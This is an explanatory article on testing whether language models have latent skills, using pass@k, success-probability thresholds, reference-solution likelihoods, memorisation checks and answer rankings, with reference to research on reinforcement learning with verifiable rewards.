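# Testing whether a language model has a skill with likelihoods, support estimates and partial solutions

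## What it means to have a skill that sampling does not show

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore sample many attempts and count the correct ones. This count can miss a skill the model has, even after thousands of attempts, or suggest one it lacks because an attempt succeeded by luck.

A latent skill is an ability that a model does not ordinarily show but does show after a specified change to its sampling, prompt, context or training. Researchers look for latent skills by counting successes, but they also compute the probability that a model gives to a correct solution, check whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones, estimate how much of its possible output has not yet appeared, or supply part of a solution and let the model continue.

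Much of this work is meant to help settle a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Some researchers think this teaches the model new abilities, while others think it only brings out what the base model (the model before RLVR) could already do.

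### From token probabilities to pass@k

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which yields probabilities that sum to 1. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker.

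By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the text. In this sense, a language model is a probability distribution over texts.

The product of hundreds of token probabilities is awkwardly small, so researchers add the natural logs of the probabilities instead. The sum is the text's log-probability, measured in nats. It is never above zero, and it falls as a text gets longer. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 means that its average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among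 four equally likely tokens.

Suppose a prompt asks for 6 × 7, and one correct trace (the full text of an attempt, reasoning and answer together) has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The trace's probability is their product, 0.02. Its log-probability is about −3.9 nats, and its perplexity is exp(3.9/3), or about 3.7. If the only other correct trace has probability 0.03, then the success probability s(x), the chance that one sampled attempt at problem x is correct, is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

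In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write s(x) as the sum of the probabilities of all correct traces. Nobody can list every correct trace for a real problem, so the probability of any one of them is only a lower bound on s(x), possibly a very low one.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, it equals 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.05, pass@k is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred. Testers usually estimate it by sampling more than k attempts and calculating the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one success. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

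### Why support needs a threshold

Researchers studying RLVR often ask whether a correct solution lies in the base model's support, the set of outcomes to which a distribution gives more than zero probability. Taken literally, the question is trivial. The softmax gives every token some probability because the exponential of a finite score is never zero, so every finite text that the generation rules permit has some probability too. Even the weakest model's support therefore contains a correct solution to any problem, provided the solution fits within the permitted length. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar limit of pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, noting that with an astronomically large k, even uniform sampling of tokens would produce a correct path. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular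 100-token solution this way is 1 in 10^500 per attempt.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once under unlimited resampling. With an untruncated softmax, that set already includes every problem whose answer the agent is permitted to write, so training cannot enlarge it. The paper's experiments instead measured success within 64 attempts, which is a more useful quantity.

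The revised version of *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) replaces zero with a threshold, ε. For a given model, checker and decoding settings, s(x) is the probability that one response to problem x passes the check, and the problem is accessible if s(x) > ε. Because s(x) is the combined probability of all correct responses, a problem can be accessible even if each correct response is very improbable.

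Decoding settings matter as much as the threshold. Temperature rescales the scores before the softmax, and values below 1 favour the tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, and discards the rest. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Under such settings, a solution that needs a discarded token at any step has a probability of zero, even if the model's unmodified softmax gave that token 1%. Literal support then no longer includes every possible output, but it depends on settings that are not part of the model.

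There is no natural value for ε, and the choice can decide the result of the test. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training has moved the boundary if previously unsolved problems become solvable under the same large sampling budget. Wu and colleagues report results on dice problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. Their base model solved 48% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each, 86% within 4,096 and all of them within 8,192. The RLVR-trained model solved all of them within 32. By the proposed criterion, training moved the boundary if the budget is 1,024 attempts per problem, but not if it is 8,192.

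### What zero successes prove

Suppose a model fails a problem n times in a row. The exact 95% upper limit on s(x) is the value u at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 1,024 failures the limit is about 0.3%. After 8,192 it is about 0.037%. A tester may conclude that the success probability is probably below that figure, but the failures do not show that it is zero, or even that it is tiny by the standards of the texts a model could write. The chance of seeing at least one success is small over a wide range of values of s(x) that are still well above nothing:

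| Success probability s(x) | At least one success in 1,024 attempts | At least one success in 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The limit is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so lowering it below one in a million takes about three million failures without a success. The calculation assumes independent attempts under fixed settings and applies to one problem at a time. If a hundred problems each have a success probability exactly at the limit, about five will show no successes.

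A single success can also mislead, because most checkers for mathematics look only at the final answer. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a 99.97% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 8,192 tries. Models do not guess uniformly, and the base model that Wu and colleagues tested solved only 80% of the 2025 problems in that many tries, but one correct answer among thousands of attempts is still weak evidence of reasoning.

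To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues manually read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved more than 0% but less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024 it did so for 5 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. Lucky guesses were therefore a minority in these samples, though the AIME sample is very small.

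### Three claims under one name

"The model has the skill, although sampling does not show it" can mean at least three things.

Saying that a model has a skill that sampling does not show can be a claim about production, recognition or elicitation. A production claim is that the model does write correct solutions, but too rarely for them to show up in ordinary use or in the number of samples the tester can draw. A recognition claim is that the model gives more probability to a right answer than to a wrong one when a tester supplies both. An elicitation claim is that the model fails unaided but succeeds after a hint, a partial solution or a little training.

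None of these implies another. A model that gives a sound proof a probability of 10^−60 and a flawed one 10^−70 ranks them correctly by a factor of ten billion, but will practically never write either. A model that guesses uniformly on the AIME gets the right answer about once in a thousand attempts, but doesn't prefer it to any other answer. Elicitation is the hardest claim to state well because it depends on how much help the model gets. If a hint contains the answer, the model may only be copying it, and long enough training may teach the model a skill it didn't have. A claim of elicitation means little unless we know how much help the model got and how a model without the skill would have done with the same help.

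| Claim | What has to be true | Measures that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | s(x) exceeds a stated ε under stated decoding settings | Pass@k; the log-probability of a reference solution (a correct solution from a person or a stronger model); the perplexity of another model's correct traces; likelihood ratios and coverage; estimates of unseen outputs |
| Recognition | Right answers get more probability than wrong ones | Rankings of supplied answers |
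| Elicitation | A stated amount of help or training raises s(x) | Continuation from a partial solution; the results of later training |

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues compared pass@k curves before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and stay within its bounds, which is a production claim about the base model.

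Later papers proposed mechanisms for the loss at large k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to problems that the base model solves only rarely, because training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it ever samples a correct solution. Liu (2026) offers a theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treating a model as a mixture of solution strategies and RLVR as a shift of probability towards the strategies that succeed most often on average. If each strategy is the only route to some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers success on some problem. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one at large k. The theorem assumes that the set of strategies and their success rates stay fixed, so it does not cover training that builds a new strategy or improves an old one, which is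 what the other side believes happens.

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@k falls at large k but deny that this shows the model has not learned. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. They also trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. That supports an elicitation claim, but eight failures are weak evidence that more attempts would also fail. Chen and colleagues calculate that a problem with a 5% chance of success per attempt yields eight straight failures 66% of the time, and 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it.

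Zhai and colleagues report that training expanded the set of problems that agents with a search tool could solve. Out of 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the base agent missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base agent solved. On mathematics problems without the tool, which the training did not include, it gained three and lost three. That many changes on an untrained task are a reason for caution about the search result. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as favourably as five to one about 11% of the time.

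The matched counts of Wu and colleagues cover far more questions. They sampled each question between 1,024 and 8,192 times, depending on the benchmark, from ProRL-1.5B-v2 and from its base, a small model that had already learned from the outputs of a stronger one. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. The other questions were 48 gains, which only the trained model solved, and 175 losses, which only the base solved. Mathematics accounts for 9 of the gains and 62 of the losses. The comparison included seven other trained models, six of which started from different bases. Each of the seven also lost more questions than it gained, though several did so by only a handful.

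Chance alone can move questions between these groups, since a problem with a small and unchanged success probability may yield a success in one batch and none in the next. Chen and colleagues give a test for this. If the base model fails 256 times and the trained model then succeeds c times in 256, the probability that chance put all c successes in the later batch is one half for c = 1, about 3% for c = 5 and below 1% for c = 7. Wu and colleagues' counts record only whether a success occurred, not how many, so they can't be used to separate real gains from chance ones. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the imbalance between gains and losses. If no success probability had changed, each of the 223 questions that switched would have been equally likely to go either way. The actual split of 48 to 175 is more than eight standard deviations from even, which shows that training reduced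 the number of problems this model could solve at these budgets.

Whether the 48 gains are new abilities remains open. Wu and colleagues suggest, for puzzles where they saw similar gains, that training may have made the model better at combining steps it could already do separately, or at writing answers in the form the checker accepts. They also compared the perplexity of stronger models' traces on some of the questions that only one of the two models solved. The base model's failures alone don't settle the matter, because 2,048 of them put its success probability below about 0.15%, which could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10^40. If it was 1 in 10,000, RLVR made a rare success common, but if it was 1 in 10^40, no feasible amount of sampling would have found the solution, and it is reasonable to call the ability new. The 175 losses are uncertain for the same reason, since the trained model may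 still be able to produce those solutions, but too rarely for them to appear in the samples drawn.

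## The log-probability of a reference solution

A tester can compute exactly how probable a reference solution is under the model. This calculation can distinguish between probabilities that are far too small for sampling to tell apart. However, it gives the probability of only one particular text, and most problems have an enormous number of correct solutions.

### How to score a supplied solution

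The tester places the reference solution y* after the problem x, converts the whole text to tokens and runs the model over it once. The tester then takes the natural log of the probability the model assigned to each token of the reference and adds these logs to get log P(y* | x).

The sum includes the tokens of the reference solution and the end marker, but not the tokens of the problem. Without the end marker, it would be the log-probability that a response begins with the reference, even if the response goes on to change the answer.

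A few tokens often account for most of a solution's total log-probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.001 and 0.95, their logs add up to −7.3 nats, and the third token alone accounts for −6.9. The individual values are therefore worth checking as well as the sum.

The method needs probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which most commercial interfaces don't offer. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface could return log-probabilities for tokens that its non-reasoning models generated, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, but not for text in the prompt. Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities. Providers change these options between releases, so a tester has to check them for each model. A list of 20 alternatives also leaves out the reference token when the model ranks it below the top 20, and those are the steps that matter most. Anyone with a model's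 weights can compute all the values, so the experiments below relied mainly on open models.

### A lower bound on the success probability

The success probability s(x) adds up the probabilities of all correct responses, of which there may be infinitely many, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out. The reference is only one of them, so its probability is a lower bound:

s(x) ≥ P(y* | x)

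The bound holds if the checker accepts the reference and the model samples at temperature 1 without truncation. At another temperature, the tester has to rescale the scores and recompute the probabilities. The bound drops to zero if top-p sampling discards any token in the reference.

The bound is usually very loose. Suppose a reference solution has 400 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.25 nats per token. Its total log-probability is −100 nats, so its probability is about 4 in 10^44. The same model might still solve the problem in 30% of attempts, because the number of possible wordings multiplies with each choice of phrasing. If a solution has 143 places where either of two phrasings would do, and the model is equally likely to pick either one, there are about 10^43 versions of the solution. Together they can have a probability of 0.3, while each has a probability of about 3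 in 10^44.

Real models show the same gap. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) sampled up to 24 attempts at each of 579 problems from a base model and collected eight distinct correct solutions for 577 of them, so at least a third of the attempts at those problems succeeded. Yet the model's negative log-likelihood on one set of its own correct solutions was 0.453, presumably in nats per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token solution has a probability of about 1 in 10^197.

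A reference solution can prove that s(x) exceeds 1 in 1,000 only if its log-probability is above −6.9 nats. At an average loss of 0.25 nats per token, the reference can be at most 27 tokens long. A 400-token reference would have to average a loss of less than 0.017 nats per token, and a model that predicts a particular long text so accurately was probably trained on it. The bound is therefore useful mainly for short answers and memorised texts.

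A low value does not show how likely the model is to succeed. After 2,048 failures, the success probability could still be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10^40, and a reference probability of 4 in 10^44 is consistent with both. Adding references barely helps, because the probabilities of a thousand distinct references at this level sum to only 4 in 10^41.

### Dividing by length

Total log-probability favours short references. A 50-token reference with an average loss of 0.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −25, while a 400-token reference with an average loss of 0.25 has −100, even though the model predicts its tokens better on average. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, can be compared across references of different lengths. It is 1.65 for the short reference and 1.28 for the long one.

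The per-token average no longer gives a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the problem. The exponential of −0.25 is 0.78, but this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of any event, including solving the problem. Averaging can also hide the step that decides whether the model succeeds. Suppose the 400-token reference depends on one additional insight, expressed in a single token to which the model gives a probability of one in a million. That token lowers the total log-probability by 13.8 nats, but averaged over 400 tokens it raises the perplexity only from 1.28 to 1.33, which a tester who saw only the perplexity would probably not notice.

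*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways to average log-probability over a benchmark. One divides the total log-probability of all answers by their total number of tokens, so long answers dominate. The other averages within each answer first and then across answers, which gives every answer equal weight.

Per-token averages are also misleading when two models use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose model A splits a 1,200-byte solution into 400 tokens at 0.25 nats each, and model B splits it into 300 tokens at 0.32. B has the higher perplexity, but its total is −96 nats against A's −100, so it gives the solution more probability. Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing by a length that doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

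bits per byte = −log P(y* | x) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

This gives 0.120 for A and 0.115 for B. Like perplexity, it is an average and provides no bound.

Neither unit corrects errors in the model's probabilities, which are least reliable when they are very small. Training adjusts a model according to the tokens that occur, so it rarely corrects the probability of a very rare continuation. Changing that probability from 10^−6 to 10^−8 barely affects the average training loss, but it changes a reference's total by 4.6 nats. Rounding adds smaller errors, because many models compute in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which can store a score between 16 and 32 only to the nearest eighth. A difference of about one nat between two totals over many tokens may therefore come from these errors alone.

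### Scoring the answer instead of the whole solution

Most of a long reference solution's negative log-probability comes from its wording, so some researchers score only the final answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026) lets the model reason in its own words, cuts the response just before the final answer, inserts the correct answer and computes its log-probability. A high value means this reasoning leads the model towards the right answer. If the tester supplies the reference's reasoning instead, the model may only need to copy a result from the line above.

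A value for one piece of reasoning says little about the model's overall chance of success. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer when the model responds directly from its probability summed over all the reasoning the model might write first. A tester can estimate the sum by sampling N chains of reasoning, z₁ to z_N, and averaging:

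P(a* | x) ≈ (1/N) × [P(a* | x, z₁) + … + P(a* | x, z_N)]

This method estimates how often the model would produce its own reasoning and then write the reference answer a* exactly as given. If the answer is a whole number, the estimate is close to the model's success probability, which includes lucky guesses. The method gets more information from each sample than counting correct answers does, because a chain of thought that gives the right answer a 5% probability contributes 0.05, where a count would usually record a failure.

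The estimate depends on whether we average before or after taking logs. If two chains give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and one in a million, the average is 0.45. Averaging the logs instead and converting back gives about 0.001. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang et al., 2025) derives the general rule: the average log never exceeds the log of the average, and the two are equal if every chain gives the answer the same probability. Even if we average n chains before taking the log, the estimate is still too low on average. The gap shrinks as n grows, but it may shrink very slowly. If one chain in a million finds the right method, a sample of 32 will almost certainly contain no such chain, and the estimate will reflect only the answer's probability after failed reasoning.

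| What the tester scores | Relation to s(x) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reference solution | Lower bound, at temperature 1 without truncation | Extremely loose for long texts |
| The answer after the reference's reasoning | None | The reasoning may give the answer away |
| The answer after one sampled chain | None on its own | Varies greatly between chains |
| The answer averaged over many sampled chains | Estimates the chance of writing that exact answer | Misses rare successful chains |

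Even for short answers, likelihood and success can move in opposite directions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a set of about 39,000 short-answer mathematics problems, and tested it on held-out problems. They report greedy success, which is the success rate when the model always takes its most probable token.

| Training | Greedy success | Success at temperature 1 | Perplexity of the reference answer |
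|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 11.0% | 13.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward equal to the answer's log-probability | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 11.5% | 6.5% | 2.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning nearly tripled the success rate under greedy decoding but made the perplexity of the correct answers much worse. Fine-tuning on answers alone greatly improved perplexity and slightly reduced success. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that raising the correct answer's probability from 0% to 1% barely changes the expected right-or-wrong reward but greatly changes the log-probability. A model trained on such a reward can put nearly all its probability on whatever answer its reasoning reaches. When the reasoning is wrong, the correct answer gets almost no probability, and these cases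 dominate the average log-probability.

The rise in perplexity may be partly due to using a single chain per problem. With 32 chains, the perplexity after ordinary reinforcement learning was about 11, but the paper has no matching figure for the untrained model. Perplexity also did not rise in the other three combinations of model and dataset. For the same Qwen model on MATH, a collection of competition problems, it fell slightly, from 8.9 to 8.3, while greedy success rose from 21% to 56%. Success and likelihood were at best weakly related, so a fall in a reference answer's likelihood after RLVR is poor evidence that the model has lost a skill.

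### Pass rates and reference likelihood across checkpoints

Reference likelihood has been a better guide to how a family of models improves during its initial training. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The experiment used eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) per model size, leaving out some abnormal ones, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Each checkpoint attempted each problem at least 16,384 times, and up to 32,768 times if it had fewer than ten successes. Sampling was at temperature 1 without truncation, so the pass rates and the reference probabilities describe the same distribution.

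For each number of attempts k, they fitted this law:

−log(pass@k) = ξ₀(k) + K₀(k) × [−log(GoldProb)]^κ(k)

GoldProb summarises the probabilities of the benchmark's reference solutions. ξ₀ is the shortfall that would remain if the model gave every reference a probability of 1. K₀ sets the scale, and κ determines how steeply the pass rate responds to GoldProb. As k increased, ξ₀ fell towards zero and κ rose. On GSM8K, the points lay closer to this curve than to one based on training compute.

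The paper's text describes GoldProb as an average log-likelihood, but its formula averages the raw probabilities, and the two can differ greatly. For references with probabilities of 10^−10 and 10^−40, the negative log of the average probability is about 24 nats, while the average negative log-likelihood is about 58. The less probable reference has almost no effect on the first figure. The paper more likely used the formula, since the law takes the log of GoldProb, and an average log-likelihood would be negative and so have no real log. If so, a handful of the 128 references probably determine the value. These would tend to be short, because the formula doesn't correct for length.

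To test prediction, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the reference law to checkpoints trained with less compute and extrapolated to the largest model at the end of its training. On GSM8K, the fitted parameters reached their final values even when the fit used only models trained with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Laws based on compute, or on model size and training tokens, needed models within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target. The three laws still had comparable forecasting errors, with the reference law slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. On MATH, the reference law lost its advantage in stability, since κ was stable over about two orders of magnitude and the exponent of the compute law over three.

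The law describes averages over a benchmark, so it doesn't justify conclusions about a single problem. Suppose a model never solves problem A, whose reference has a log-probability of −60, but solves problem B 40% of the time, although B's reference has a log-probability of −120. More training might raise the log-probabilities to −50 for A and −100 for B, and the success rates to 5% and 60%. Likelihood and success improve together on both problems, yet the harder problem still has the more probable reference. References for different problems can differ in length and style, which stay fixed when we compare checkpoints on the same problem.

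Schaeffer and colleagues find it puzzling that the likelihood of one reference solution predicts the pass rate so well, since a problem probably has many valid solutions. They also ask whether the relationship would survive heavy optimisation. RLVR is optimisation of this kind, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the relationship would survive it, though they scored only final answers.

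### Traces from stronger models as references

The choice of reference text strongly affects how well likelihood predicts reasoning scores. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. They measured the small model after every 250 billion tokens of training, up to 3.75 trillion, and fitted curves relating each measurement to the large model's accuracy at the same stage. The results below are averages over six benchmarks. R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, and the error is measured on checkpoints left out of the fit.

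| Measurement on the small model | R² | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Its own accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Loss on the benchmark's reference text | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Loss on a frontier model's traces | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| The same loss, weighted by token | 0.87 | 1.4 |

Loss here is negative log-likelihood. The weighting in the last row multiplies each token's loss by the frontier model's confidence in that token, on the hypothesis that high-confidence tokens carry the reasoning and the others are formatting or style. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the method assigns the weights letter by letter and averages them within each token. The weighting added little. Most of the improvement came from replacing the benchmark's text with a frontier model's reasoning, which alone raised R² from 0.17 to 0.95 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

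Koh and colleagues attribute this to the frontier traces' continuous prose, which resembles the text that models train on. Across five benchmarks, the small model's loss on the frontier traces was about 75% lower than on the benchmarks' own references. Stock phrases in another set of references, such as "I hope it is correct", made the predictions worse.

They also kept traces that reached wrong answers, because early tests had found little benefit in removing them. The frontier model may have made too few errors for this to matter. Or the loss may mostly reflect how well a model predicts mathematical prose of a certain kind, in which case a wrong trace would serve almost as well as a right one.

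A falling loss is not evidence that the small model has a hidden ability to solve the problems. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, its loss improved smoothly while its accuracy was noisy and drifted in the wrong direction. The loss instead predicted the accuracy of a model thirteen times as large. The small model had become better at predicting solutions, which may be a step towards writing them, but Koh and colleagues did not test whether more sampling or a hint would get it to solve the problems.

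### Memorised references

A model may give a reference a high probability because the text was in its training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and letting them continue with their most probable tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly for 54.6% of the questions, and its continuations contained the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, neither model completed any question exactly, and Qwen's rate of correct answers fell to 2%. Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions exactly and none of the AIME 2025 questions.

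The test concerned only questions, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out that the web pages in Qwen's training data include repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions. A high likelihood for a MATH-500 reference solution under Qwen2.5-Math-7B is therefore weak evidence of mathematical skill. This directly affects the dispute over RLVR, because Chen and colleagues trained the same model in the experiments described earlier.

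Memorisation does not invalidate the lower bound, because a model that has memorised a solution will produce it. But the bound doesn't show that the model could solve a similar problem with different numbers. Reference solutions to problems written after the model's training are safer, because the model is less likely to have memorised them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues went further and generated new arithmetic expressions of any desired length. Qwen's accuracy on these fell steadily as the number of steps increased.

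An earlier paper, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024), tracked memorisation while fine-tuning Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on GSM8K and MATH. It measured both the accuracy of the model's own samples and the perplexity of the training solutions. On some problems, the model wrote correct solutions in different words before it began to copy the supplied one. On others, it went straight from wrong answers to copying. Perplexity was low by the end in both cases, so its final value did not distinguish them.

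Kang and colleagues found that a model's average accuracy on the training problems before it started copying the supplied solutions predicted its accuracy on new problems, with an R² between 0.88 and 0.97 depending on the model and dataset. They also made the model begin its solution with a neutral phrase, such as "First" or "We know that", which the supplied solution did not contain. Accuracy dropped sharply on problems the model had seldom answered correctly before it started copying, and mostly held up on the others. A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a reference solution can use the same method.

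Repeated training on the same solutions can by itself raise their likelihood by a huge factor. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, 140 updates on the same 579 solutions reduced their negative log-likelihood from 0.453 to between 0.270 and 0.277. If these are per-token figures, a 1,000-token solution became at least 10^76 times as probable. The base model had written these solutions itself, so it could already solve the problems before this training.

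### Unfamiliar wording and unusual methods

The opposite error is to read a low likelihood as a lack of skill, when likelihood also depends on wording. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has several candidate teacher models rephrase the same questions, then measures a student model's average loss on each teacher's versions. The problems stay the same, so the differences in loss come from the phrasing. The student learned best from the teachers whose phrasing gave the lowest loss. A high loss shows only that the student would not have predicted those words, though the paper interprets it as a sign that the student struggles to understand the rephrased question.

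A reference solution may also use a valid method that the model rarely chooses. A model that always uses coordinates for a certain kind of geometry problem may give a proof by complex numbers a tiny probability and still solve the problem every time. Kang and colleagues found milder cases in GSM8K, where models reached the right answer to some problems while the supplied solution still had a high perplexity.

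The probabilities of individual tokens help to diagnose such cases. A low probability at the start of a sentence, or where the solution introduces a method, may only reflect a different preference. A low probability for the result of a calculation is more serious, because the preceding text determines the result. Suppose the reference has just stated that the remaining angle is 180 − 65 − 40 degrees, and the model gives "75" a probability of 1%. A difference in wording is unlikely to explain this, but the tester still needs to check what the model would have written instead, since it might simplify the expression in two steps. Comparing the reference with a wrong solution in the same style removes some of this ambiguity.

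## Whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones

To compare a right answer with a wrong one, a tester can copy a reference solution that gives the remaining angle of a triangle as 75 degrees, change 75 to 85 in the copy, and compute the probability the model gives each version. The text before the change has the same probability in both, so any difference comes from the number and the text after it. This tests whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, which it may do even if it never writes the right answer itself.

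### Counting wins

The tester collects a set A of correct answers to question q and a set W of wrong ones, gives each answer a score S, and calculates how often the correct one wins:

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

Here a is an answer from A and w is one from W. The simplest score is the answer's log-probability. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. Multiple-choice tests are stricter, because the right answer has to score higher than every wrong answer listed.

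Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.0001 and the three listed wrong answers 0.00004, 0.00002 and 0.00001. The right answer ranks above all three and has 59% of the list's total probability. But the model would write it only once in 10,000 attempts on average, and a tester who sampled 1,000 attempts would have a 90% chance of never seeing it. More than 99.9% of the probability falls on texts outside the list, and a single wrong answer among them could have a probability of 0.6.

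The right answer is also less likely to rank first when it is compared with more wrong answers. If it has a 90% chance of ranking above each wrong answer, independently, it ranks above all of them 73% of the time when there are three, but only 0.5% of the time when there are fifty.

### From sentence pairs to multiple choice

The method comes from research on grammar. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) tested whether an older type of neural network could match a verb to a singular or plural subject. Even with four nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb, the error rate was 17%. *BLiMP* (2019) extended the approach to 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. One pair is "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores", and the model passes if it gives the first a higher probability.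 *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) treats each pair as a two-option multiple-choice question and compares the options' log-probabilities per token.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. GPT-2, an early language model, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", as we would expect if people seldom write about several moons. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message cancels this effect. Some critics object that a model that had learned grammar would not need pairs, because a single probability threshold would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues instead predicted that thresholds would separate unpaired sentences poorly, and report that their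 predictions held on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese.

In mathematics, too, a correct proof about an obscure object may be less probable than a flawed proof about triangles, so each wrong answer should address the same problem as the right one, in a similar style. Good pairs of right and wrong answers are hard to produce in bulk. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for often generating implausible sentences with little structural variety.

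### When synonyms split the probability

On a multiple-choice benchmark, the tester usually scores each option as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that this method can miss the right answer because different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, which they call surface form competition. For example, one question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" then gets very little and may score below "puddle".

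Testers use two main corrections. Length normalisation compares the options by log-probability per token instead of total log-probability. The correction for prior frequency divides the option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral stub, such as "the answer is:":

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | stub)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.000001 after the stub, while "puddle" has 0.01 and 0.001. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 1,000 times as likely and "puddle" only 10 times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" ranks higher despite its lower probability.

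Holtzman and colleagues compared these rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The correction for prior frequency was best or tied for best on most datasets at every model size, but there were large exceptions. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model:

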